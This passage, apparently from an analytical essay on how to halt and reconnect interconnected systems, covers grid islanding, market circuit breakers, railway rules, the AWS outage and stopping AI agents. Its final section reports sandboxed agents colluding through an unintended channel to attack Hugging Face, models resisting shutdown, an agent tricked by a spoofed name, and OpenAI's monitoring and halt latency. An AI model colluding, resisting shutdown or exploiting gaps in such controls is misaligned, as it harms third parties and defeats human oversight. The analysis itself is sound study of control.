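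One line disconnected at 4:33 p.m. About a minute later, the French and Spanish operators agreed to reduce the flow into Spain from 2,500 to 1,200 MW. Before the reduction took effect, the fire disconnected the other line. The phase angle between France and Spain rose to nearly 90 degrees, but the grid stayed stable for more than a minute. Then a relay disconnected an overloaded line in south-western France, and Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

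The remaining alternating-current links across the border opened within about four seconds. France and Spain had installed loss-of-synchronism relays at both ends of each link for this purpose. They had chosen in advance where to split the grid, and the relays determined the timing. Choosing the location did not require an elaborate search because only a few lines cross the border.

The new island was short about 2,500 MW, or about 7 percent of its 35,400 MW demand. With ENTSO-E's estimate of 4 seconds for H, the equation gives a frequency fall of 0.44 hertz per second. Instruments near the centre of the peninsula measured 0.5 to 0.6 hertz per second. Generators that disconnected during the fall probably explain at least part of the difference.

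In total, 3,764 MW of generation disconnected, more than the original shortage. In Spain, the largest known cause of these disconnections was high voltage, which followed the loss of demand and of the links to France. Automatic equipment switched off 2,302 MW of storage pumps and 4,872 MW of other demand. The second figure would be 4,306 MW using a lower number for Portugal given elsewhere in ENTSO-E's account. The frequency stopped falling at 48.68 hertz, and the peninsula rejoined the rest of Europe after about half an hour. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, stresses that small generators on local networks must stay connected during such an event.

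### South Australia, 28 September 2016

South Australia's island collapsed in less than a second. The fullest account is *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) by AEMO, the company that operates the grid in eastern and southern Australia.

Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the voltage dipped six times within two minutes. Wind turbines in the state could ride through each dip, but most had a setting that limited how many they would ride through in two minutes. Five wind farms had a limit of two dips, and three others had a limit of five. These eight farms and one with a different design reduced their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds. AEMO did not know about the setting. The wind farms' computer models did not include it, so a simulation would not have predicted the loss.

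Extra power flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria over the Heywood Interconnector until the two states' grids lost synchronism. A relay then opened the interconnector, as designed. South Australia lost about 900 MW of supply, roughly half its demand of 1,826 MW, and its grid frequency fell by about 6 hertz per second.

The state's load shedding worked in stages between 49 and 47.5 hertz, and each stage took 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to disconnect customers. A frequency falling at 6 hertz per second drops from 49 to 47 hertz in a third of a second, and generators are allowed to disconnect below 47 hertz. The generators disconnected before load shedding had cut off enough customers, and all 850,000 customers lost power.

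The same interconnector had opened on three earlier occasions after a sudden loss of generation in South Australia, and each time load shedding kept the island running. The table shows AEMO's figures and the rate of fall in frequency they imply. With the shortage in MW and the stored energy in megawatt-seconds (MWs), the rate in hertz per second is 50 times the shortage divided by twice the stored energy.

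| Separation | Peak flow before it | Stored rotational energy | Calculated fall per second | Demand disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 950 MW | 10,693 MWs | 2.2 hertz | 1,130 MW |
| March 2004 | 825 MW | 7,617 MWs | 2.7 hertz | 650 MW |
| March 2005 | 900 MW | 11,127 MWs | 2.0 hertz | 580 MW |
| September 2016 | 890 MW | 3,000 MWs | 7.4 hertz | All |

The calculated rate for 2016 is higher than AEMO's 6 hertz per second, partly because the equation leaves out customers' electric motors, which also give up energy as they slow down. Both rates are above 4 hertz per second, and AEMO's simulations suggest that load shedding was very likely to work up to 3 and very unlikely to work above 4. The lost imports were similar all four times, but in 2016 far fewer heavy rotating generators were running.

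South Australia's frequency fell about 17 times as fast as Iberia's, more because of its larger shortage than its lower stored energy. Relative to demand, its shortage was about seven times as large and its stored energy was about 2.4 times smaller.

More stored energy alone might not have kept South Australia's grid running. AEMO estimates that even if load shedding had disconnected 60 percent of demand in time, the remaining 800 MW or so might have been too much for the island's generators. Disconnecting so much demand at once can also raise the voltage enough to trip the generators.

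The interconnector was also not the ideal place to cut. AEMO found that the natural boundary between the two groups of generators lay inside South Australia. Two gas generators near the border were moving with Victoria's frequency, but the cut left them on the South Australian side, where high voltage disconnected them about 0.2 seconds later. They had been supplying only about 80 MW, too little to explain the collapse.

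After the blackout, AEMO limited the flow on the interconnector so that losing it would not make the frequency fall faster than 3 hertz per second. Given the grid's stored energy on the afternoon of the blackout, the limit would have been 360 MW, but the interconnector was carrying about 500 MW before the wind farms cut their output. A grid that has to survive a split may therefore import less power on ordinary days or pay to run more local generators.

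### Removing small parts early

Load shedding came too late in South Australia. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) examines how much shutting down part of a network earlier could help. It uses the Motter and Lai model, in which every pair of nodes exchanges traffic along the shortest path. The operator deliberately removes the least-loaded nodes after the first failure but before any overloaded node fails.

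A line of five nodes, A–B–C–D–E, shows why removing a node on purpose can help. If every node sends one unit to every other, 16 units start at, end at or pass through C, the busiest node. A handles only 8, all of which start or end there, but they use capacity all along the line. Removing A lowers the load on C from 16 to 10 and leaves the other four nodes connected.

Motter tested this on artificial networks of 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links. Each node could carry 50 percent more than its normal load. Removing the five most heavily loaded nodes started a cascade that left only about 6 percent of the network connected. When Motter also removed the best number of lightly loaded nodes straight away, about 60 percent stayed connected. Removing too few nodes let the cascade continue. Removing more than about 40 percent largely stopped it, but nearly all the remaining damage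 came from the removals.

The strategy needs no new equipment, so Motter calls it costless, but it is a form of load shedding, and customers at the removed nodes lose service. The operator must also act before the cascade spreads. The benefit may be much smaller on a power grid, where most lines connect places near each other. According to *Cascading failures in spatially-embedded random networks* (2013), the strategy is likely to have little success in such networks, because they spread load more evenly and have fewer nodes that add much traffic while carrying little for others.

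### What a split gives up

One objection to controlled islanding is that it cuts off outside power when the failing area needs it most. South Australia's blackout partly supports this objection. When the state's wind farms reduced their output, the interconnector automatically made up the difference, and the grid collapsed only after the interconnector was lost. AEMO's simulations suggest that shedding load within about a tenth of a second of the jump in flow could have kept the two states connected. In the 2003 simulation, load shedding without a split also achieved much of the benefit of splitting.

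The objection is much weaker once two areas have lost synchronism, because the link can no longer deliver steady power. A split also protects the rest of the grid. Victoria's grid became stable again after South Australia separated. When Iberia separated, the frequency in the rest of continental Europe rose only to 50.06 hertz, according to ENTSO-E's *Outage of French Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021 update* (2021). On 8 January 2021, the continental grid split in two for an hour without major effects on customers on either side (ENTSO-E, 2021).

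*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a sandpile model to study how many links two grids should have in the first place. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall at random on the nodes of two networks. A node with more grains than it can hold passes one to each neighbour, which may then overflow too. The researchers varied the fraction of nodes with a link to the other network.

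Raising this fraction from 0.05 percent to 7.5 percent cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70 percent, because the other network absorbed some of the excess load. Above 7.5 percent, the chance rose again. More links let more cascades spread from the other network, and they also increase the total load the two networks can hold, so cascades can grow larger.

Even the best number of links makes small cascades more common than in isolated networks, and it can worsen the largest cascades across the two networks combined. If the networks differ, for example in how often cascades begin, only one of them can have its best number of links.

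The 7.5 percent figure is not a target for real grids. In the model, load moves only between neighbours and an overloaded node keeps working, whereas in a real grid power shifts along all available routes at once and a disconnected line stays out of service. The model's links are also permanent. Operators who can disconnect links in an emergency can keep more of them for mutual support on ordinary days, as long as they disconnect them before a neighbour's failure spreads across.

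## How wide to halt, in what order, and how to restart

A grid operator can see on a map which lines a cut would cross. The links between financial markets are harder to see because many exist only while traders keep making certain trades, some of which stopped in October 1987.

### The case for stopping related markets together

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) found that surprisingly few institutions did much of the selling. Some used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling mechanically as prices fall. Three of these portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold index futures equivalent to $2.8 billion of shares.

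Arbitrage traders passed the selling pressure from futures to shares, as they do on ordinary days. They sent their share orders through DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated system, but DOT was no longer useful for arbitrage after midday. Share and futures prices moved apart, and both markets came close to free fall. The task force concluded that shares, futures and options were "in fact one market" and recommended coordinated trading halts.

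The crash shows that losing the link did harm, but it is weaker evidence for joint halts, since nobody tried one that day. Some exchanges improvised their own halts. The Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) reports that the Chicago futures and options exchanges at one point suspended trading in share-based contracts. The New York exchange was officially open, but more than 20 percent of the underlying shares were not trading. The heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators later argued that planned halts across all markets, if rare, would be better than unplanned ones.

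In July 1988 the New York and Chicago exchanges proposed to halt together for an hour after a large fall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan for Market Circuit Breakers Draws Criticism* (1988). The rules took effect that October, but New York's threshold depended on the Dow and Chicago's on the S&P 500 future, so one market could still stop before the other.

The New York Stock Exchange had also proposed a rule that barred arbitrage orders from DOT, its electronic order system, once the Dow had moved 50 points. Arbitrage keeps stock and futures prices in line, so restricting it made the two markets more likely to halt at different times. As share prices rose over the years, 50 points became a small move, and the rule took effect about 310 times in 1997.

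Different daily limits can also leave traders short of cash. In 1998 shares could fall 30 percent in a day but futures only 20 percent. Suppose shares fall 30 percent, and a trader loses $30 million on options but should gain $30 million on futures. The futures price stops at its limit, so her clearing house credits her with only $20 million. She has to find $10 million that day even though her positions offset each other, and many other traders may need to borrow at the same time.

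### Whether traders move to markets that stay open

Advocates of coordination usually argue that traders will go wherever they can still trade. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy calls this inevitable when only one of several connected markets stops. Subrahmanyam's model also predicts that some traders will move to a smaller market.

European data show the opposite for venues that trade the same stock. In *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, Clapham, Gomber and Panz studied 2,337 short interruptions on the German exchange Deutsche Börse. During these interruptions, trading on the other venues fell significantly and Deutsche Börse's market share rose sharply. They found no sign that volatility spread to the other venues.

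Guillaumie and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 10,000 securities across the European Union in 2016. They call it a hidden circuit breaker because trading on the smaller venues nearly stops even though no rule requires it to. Investors wait for the main exchange's auction to set a price. After the interruptions, volatility was lower but spreads were wider.

The two European studies do not settle the argument about shares and futures, because neither tests a halt in shares alone while futures keep trading. A small venue that takes its price from the main exchange is of little use when that exchange stops. Index futures, by contrast, often lead share prices, so the futures market could keep setting prices if only the stock exchange stopped. Coordination therefore seems to matter more when the market that stays open can lead prices than when it normally follows them.

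### The American ladder of limits

The current market-wide thresholds date from after the 2010 flash crash. The Dow fell 9.2 percent that day, just short of the 10 percent that would have halted the whole market. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), published by the stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. The new rule lowered the thresholds and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, which made it easier to halt shares and futures together.

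American rules now start with a narrow restriction and widen it in steps:

| Step | Trigger | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | Always in force during the trading day | Trades too far from the share's recent average price | The band moves with the average |
| Limit state | The price reaches the edge of the band | Trades beyond the edge | Somebody offers a better price within 15 seconds |
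| Pause in one share | The limit state lasts 15 seconds | All trading in that share | An auction after five minutes, or later if the exchange extends the pause |
| First market-wide halt | The S&P 500 is down 7 percent before 3:25 p.m. | All shares | Trading resumes after 15 minutes |
| Second market-wide halt | The S&P 500 is down 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. | All shares | Trading resumes after 15 minutes |
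| Third market-wide halt | The S&P 500 is down 20 percent | All shares | Trading resumes the next trading day |

The steps are less connected than the table suggests. The market-wide halt depends only on the index, however many individual securities pause. On 24 August 2015 there were more than a thousand pauses but no market-wide halt. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a study of that morning for the New York Stock Exchange, many market makers said they would have bought more if they had been able to. They blamed, among other things, pauses in the securities they used for hedging and the fear that a market-wide halt would follow.

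Wilson and colleagues listed a market-wide halt triggered by the number of paused securities as an idea for further study. The Chicago Fed had suggested a similar rule in 1998, and the Chicago options exchange had used one in 1987. Such a rule would respond directly to the loss of prices and hedges, but a fault in the pause rule could then stop the whole market. Many funds paused several times on 24 August, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on whether it counted pauses or paused securities.

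### When to stop one part and when to stop everything

A narrow halt makes sense if the fault lies in one participant and the others can operate without it. When a mistaken trade sent Anadarko's shares to almost $100,000, stopping every other share would have achieved nothing. A wider halt makes more sense if the others depend on the stopped part for a price or a hedge, or if nobody can tell which part is faulty. A wider halt also requires demand that can wait, unlike demand for electricity.

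How widely to halt also depends on whether the other participants share the fault. On 13 March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country after two crashes abroad. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence that the crashes might have had the same cause. The planes were nearly identical in design, so a fault in one was probably present in the others.

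The argument was weaker for oil rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

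Designers may underestimate the harm a wide halt does. Moser (1990) points out that they plan for the uses they expect and tend to overlook people who rely on the system in other ways. Those people lose service too, but nobody counts their losses when setting the threshold.

Operators can halt only the parts of a system that they can tell apart and control separately, so a narrow halt is sometimes impossible. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

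### Warning the train behind

Railways had to work out early on what order trains should stop in, because a stopped train endangers the one behind it. Signals normally allow only one train at a time into each stretch of track. If a train broke down where the signals could not protect it, the crew had to go back along the line to warn approaching trains.

Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez quotes, the guard at the rear of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he placed detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of an approaching train, on the rail. He put one a quarter of a mile behind the stopped train, one at half a mile, and three more at three-quarters of a mile or beyond.

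A driver who heard an explosion had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal, so the rule did not depend on a second message getting through.

The method was slow. A guard walking at 3 miles an hour needs 15 minutes to cover three-quarters of a mile, which a train at 30 miles an hour covers in 90 seconds. As trains became faster, railways turned to radio, telephones and a clip that connects the two rails electrically. The clip makes the signalling system register the track as occupied, so the signals behind the train automatically change to danger.

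When a participant in a system loses contact, it should do whatever leaves it in a safe state, which may mean carrying on. Railways can treat silence as danger because a train that stops behind a red signal is usually safe. But if every power station disconnected when it lost contact with the control room, a failed telephone line could black out a region.

People who raise an alarm also need to know that somebody has received it. On the London Underground, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver but does not stop the train, because passengers can get off more safely at a platform. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

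### Letting unfinished work reach a safe state

Because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, the FAA's 2019 order let planes already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing" but forbade them to take off again. It also allowed special permits for flying empty planes to places where airlines could store or repair them. Passengers already in the air remained exposed to the suspected fault until they landed, but the number of exposed passenger flights could only fall.

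SEBI followed the same sequence when it barred Jane Street from new trades but gave it time to close its positions. In both cases the regulator first stopped new work, then let work already under way finish. This is harder to justify when finishing the work does the damage, as it would have with Knight Capital's runaway orders.

A stopped machine may also depend on something still running. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Too few hand brakes were on to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked out, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Perez notes that the rules introduced afterwards covered how to secure a stopped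 train. A safe order would have been to apply enough hand brakes before shutting down the locomotive.

### Restarting on a timer or on a condition

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order after about 20 months, once it had specified the repairs each plane needed. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, airlines also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance before flying the planes again. Anthropic likewise trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the government's order, then restored access to its models in stages.

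Market halts usually end on a timer, which lets traders plan but does not guarantee that the market is ready to reopen. Susan Phillips, a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in *Circuit Breakers* (1997) that the market-wide rule had never stopped trading, so nobody had experience of restarting trading after such a halt. The rule first halted trading 13 days later, and soon after trading resumed, prices reached a second threshold and triggered another halt.

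Exchanges commonly restart trading in a paused share with an auction to find the single price at which the most shares can trade. To guard against mistakes, they may limit how far that price can be from the price of the last trade. On 24 August 2015, this limit slowed the recovery.

Suppose, for example, that a fund's holdings are worth $80 a share, but a burst of selling has pushed its price down to $60, where trading pauses. The fund can reopen at most 5 percent above its last price, and trading pauses again once the price rises another 5 percent. The fund reopens at $63 and pauses at about $66, then reopens at about $69 and pauses at about $73. It then reopens at about $77 and climbs to $80. The recovery takes three pauses, or at least 15 minutes, even if every buyer knew from the start what the fund was worth.

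Wilson and colleagues concluded that so many pauses in quick succession had made it harder for prices to recover. They proposed that exchanges extend a pause until buy and sell orders were closer to balance, and that orders from all venues go into a single auction. NYSE Arca was already widening its limits on reopening prices, introducing automatic extensions, and making sure that new price bands had arrived before trading resumed. Wilson and colleagues wrote for the company that owns Arca, which makes their criticism of its rules somewhat more credible.

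A longer pause gives buyers more time to arrive, but it keeps sellers from getting out and leaves other markets without a price for longer. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examined a small stock market during the crash of October 1987. The market's circuit breakers reduced the initial loss and the imbalance of orders at the next day's opening, but did not change how far prices eventually fell.

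A timer can also stop a market that has just gone through an auction. Three of the American halts in March 2020 came within minutes of the opening. A critic quoted in IFLR's *PRIMER* called it senseless to hold an opening auction, halt trading and then wait 15 minutes for another auction. One remedy would be to measure the fall from the opening price instead of the previous day's close. The market would then stay open after bad overnight news, but it could lose much more in total before a halt.

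### Reconnecting separated grids

Two grids that have been running separately must match before operators can join them. Their voltages and frequencies have to be close, and their alternating currents have to be nearly in step. If the frequencies differ by Δf hertz, the angle between the grids changes by

360 × Δf degrees per second

If one grid runs at 50 hertz and the other at 49.9, the phase angle between them changes by 36 degrees a second, so they line up for only a moment every ten seconds. Reducing the difference to 0.01 hertz slows the change to 3.6 degrees a second and gives operators ten times as long to close the switch.

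If operators close the breaker between two grids when the grids are far out of step, a very large current flows and may damage equipment. Even if they close it when the grids are in step, a large difference in frequency can make the grids swing against each other until relays separate them again. In most of the failed attempts to rejoin Europe's grids in 2006, operators connected them when the frequency difference was too large.

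Generators and customers also have to return at a pace the grid can handle. In 2006, German wind turbines reconnected automatically and too quickly for the grid.

### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was down in northern Virginia for less than three hours. Many services that depended on it took more than eleven hours longer to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the delay.

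The fault began in DNS, the directory where programs look up a service's network address. One AWS program regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program independently apply these plans to the directory, so updates can continue if one copy fails.

On the night of 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region, and engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

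| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses, and a backlog of server leases builds up |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new requests and begin restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | All servers have leases again, and a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off the automatic removal of capacity |
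| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start new virtual machines normally |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers turn automatic removal back on |

Virtual machines that were already running kept working. But AWS manages its physical servers through leases, records that expire unless a program called a lease manager regularly checks each server. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage, and AWS could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

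When DynamoDB returned, the lease managers tried to restore a very large number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts expired before the managers could finish them. This added new attempts to the queue, so the managers kept working without making progress.

Suppose a manager can handle 1,000 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and 20,000 servers request leases at once. The manager handles 5,000 in time. The other 15,000 requests expire, and those servers send new ones, which join the back of the queue. If the manager still works through the expired requests first, it needs 15 minutes, and by then the new requests have expired too, so it never catches up. If engineers instead empty the queue and admit 5,000 servers every five minutes, all 20,000 have leases after 20 minutes.

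AWS engineers did something similar. They had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first. They then restricted incoming work and restarted some of the lease managers, which cleared their queues.

After the repair, the system that sent network settings to new virtual machines became the next bottleneck because it had hours of delayed updates to process. Customers could start machines, but the machines could not communicate properly.

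This disrupted the health checks of AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among machines. The checking system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks alternated between failing and passing even where the load balancer and the machines behind it were healthy. Each failure took capacity out of service until a later check passed. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic procedure that removed load-balancer capacity in entire zones. Customers saw errors when the remaining capacity could not carry their traffic. The errors stopped when engineers turned off the automatic procedure.

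AWS shut down machines that ran Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on request, because health checks had failed. Replacements were hard to start, so engineers shed load during the restart by holding back background jobs to serve the requests that users were waiting for. Some Redshift databases stayed unavailable until the next morning because software had tried to replace their machines when no new ones could start.

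AWS's support site was designed to carry on without its account-data service if that service failed. But the service kept responding with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A rule that applies when a system stops responding, like the railway's, doesn't protect against incorrect responses.

### Limiting automatic removal

After the outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can automatically remove when health checks fail. It also planned to test lease recovery regularly and to admit new work based on queue length. It switched off the automatic DNS programs worldwide until it could fix them.

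A limit on removals protects against a faulty health check but keeps some faulty servers in service. Suppose that twelve servers run at 60 percent of capacity and a health check reports that six have failed. Without a limit, the system removes all six, and the load on the other six rises to 120 percent of their capacity. With a limit of four removals, eight servers remain, each at 90 percent.

| What the check got right | Requests that fail without a limit | Requests that fail with a limit of four |
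|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all twelve servers work | At least 17 percent | None |
| Everything: six servers are broken | At least 17 percent | At least 25 percent |

The limit is better when the check is wrong and may be worse when the check is right. But the 17 percent figure holds only if overloaded servers keep working at full capacity. If they crash instead, as in Google's examples, removing all six could bring down the whole service.

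The safe limit depends on spare capacity. At 60 percent load, the twelve servers can lose four, but not five, and still carry all the traffic. At 90 percent load, they can lose only one. A limit that is safe at night may be too high at peak hours unless the system recalculates it as traffic changes.

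## Stopping one agent in a group of AI agents

AWS's servers were largely interchangeable, so engineers could calculate how many the system could lose and still work, but AI agents that work together usually do different jobs. Each agent is also a combination of programs and machines that may belong to several companies, so "stopping" it can mean several things.

### Where a halt can be applied

Perez distinguishes the model inside an agent, which only produces text, from the program around it, which holds the accounts and carries out the model's requests. He lists six places to halt an agent:

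| Place | Who usually controls it | What continues after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's connections to tools | The company using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The model, which other programs can still use; the agent's program can also start again elsewhere |
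| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with its tool requests already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Machines already in use, since export controls only limit who can acquire processors |
| The power supply | The utility or data centre | Anything the agent has already set in motion elsewhere |

None of these halts recalls a message or reverses a payment. Cutting the power may also destroy the records that investigators need.

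In a July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of hacking ability began exchanging messages through a shared store of software components. They sent more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Stopping one of the 700 agents would have achieved little. Closing the shared store would have cut an unintended channel between the agents, but they would have kept running.

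Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for a halt at several places at once. He separately reviewed 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but missing, the gap was usually legal, except in incidents involving agents, where it was usually technical.

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, so a halt needs controls that the agent cannot change. Other models obey too readily. In a case Perez describes, a stranger got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights by changing his display name to match the owner's.

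### A halt with no available boundary

Stopping a model at its provider affects everyone who uses it, unless the provider can tell its users apart. That is why everyone lost access to two Anthropic models after the US order of June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

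CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had little time to look for a narrower solution. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take Fable down. By contrast, when Iberia separated from the European grid in 2021, the operators had already chosen the boundary and installed relays along it.

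The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could find, and apologized to customers for the disruption. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The two models stopped together, with almost no warning to the people who depended on them. The cyber-defenders lost a tool meant to help them protect other systems. Anthropic's statement includes no figures for interrupted work. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers had probably built much around it. The same order would probably have done more damage a year after release.

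Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers had a substitute. But a slightly less reliable model can fail much more often on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and all of them must succeed, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step completes about 90 percent of tasks, while one with 97 percent accuracy per step completes about 74 percent.

After the withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Such checks would allow a narrower halt next time. They are harder to apply to agents, because one agent may work for people of several nationalities under one company account.

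### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has built a much narrower halt for its own research. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model, including jobs that train and test agents, and can stop a single job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is one of the safeguards that OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

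*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains the delay. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model being trained and can pause a job themselves. They send the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The software stores recent permissions temporarily, so a cancelled one can remain usable for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

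A 35-second halt is faster than most halts by people. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so at that rate, halting within 35 seconds of deciding to stop would have limited further losses to about $6 million. But an agent that issues a command every two seconds can issue 17 more in that time, and 700 such agents can issue about 12,000. The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act, which was most of the delay at Knight.

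Control Room cuts off model output, so commands that have already reached a tool may still run. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it is working again. A fault in the halt system would therefore stop all of OpenAI's most advanced research jobs at once. This design is reasonable for research, which can usually wait, but it would be riskier for agents that manage deliveries or hospital appointments. OpenAI uses different systems to shut down the models it offers to the public.

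### What the other agents experience

Suppose a company uses a group of agents to buy supplies. The orchestrator asks a payment agent to pay an invoice, and an operator stops the payment agent partway through.

If an agent is halted while paying an invoice, the orchestrator that assigned the job receives no reply and cannot tell whether the payment went out. Suppose the job takes ten seconds and the payment leaves after seven. If the halt comes at a random moment during the job, there is a 30 percent chance that the agent has paid without reporting it. An orchestrator that always gives the job to a substitute will then pay twice in 30 percent of cases, and one that never retries will leave the invoice unpaid in 70 percent.

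A substitute also starts without what the stopped agent had learned during the job, for example that a supplier had recently changed banks. If the operator stopped the first agent for doing something harmful, a substitute with the same model and instructions may well do the same.

The stopped agent may have started agents of its own. If it started three and each of those started two more, nine agents are still running with nothing to collect their results. Some may wait indefinitely, while others make purchases that nobody needs any more.

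Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account. They usually stay valid after the program stops, so another copy of the agent, or anyone who obtained the keys, can still use them. Cancelling them prevents this, but if several agents share one key, cancelling it stops all of them, including any in the middle of a payment.

Scheduled actions are easy to overlook because nothing happens at the moment of the halt. They can pile up during a pause, as they did before an outage at OpenAI. A software circuit breaker had paused some of the operations that assign computers to models. The pause did no visible harm, but other automated systems kept adding changes to the queue, based on information that was going out of date. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took many of the programs that serve models out of service together. The disruption lasted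 about 30 minutes.

Finally, the stopped agent may have left a false entry in shared memory. If it marked an invoice as paid but was stopped before sending the money, the other agents will keep treating the invoice as settled. The orchestrator is less likely to notice this than a missing reply, because the false entry looks like any other.

### A silent agent and a wrong one

A small calculation shows how differently an agent's silence and its errors can affect a group. Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and a coin flip breaks any tie.

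| State of the group | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| All five agents work normally | 94 percent |
| One agent is silent | 90 percent |
| One agent always votes for the wrong answer | 82 percent |

Stopping an agent that is always wrong improves the result by about 8 percentage points, while stopping a good one worsens it by less than 5. Stopping an agent in this group is therefore worthwhile when the chance that it is always wrong exceeds about 38 percent. But agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a real group of five is probably less reliable than the table shows.

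In other arrangements, silence can be as damaging as error:

| Arrangement | If one agent is silent | If one agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes its result to the next | Every later agent waits | The error reaches the end unless a later agent catches it |
| Hierarchy: an orchestrator directs the others | One result is missing, or all new work stops if the orchestrator is the silent one | The orchestrator may reject a bad result, but its own errors reach everyone |
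| Shared pool: agents take tasks from a common list | Others take over, except for tasks the silent agent had already claimed | Any agent can pick up the false result |
| Peer network: each agent talks to a few neighbours | The neighbours lose one source | The error can spread from neighbour to neighbour |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared arrangements of agents by giving six existing multi-agent systems programming, mathematics, translation and text-evaluation tasks. They made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages.

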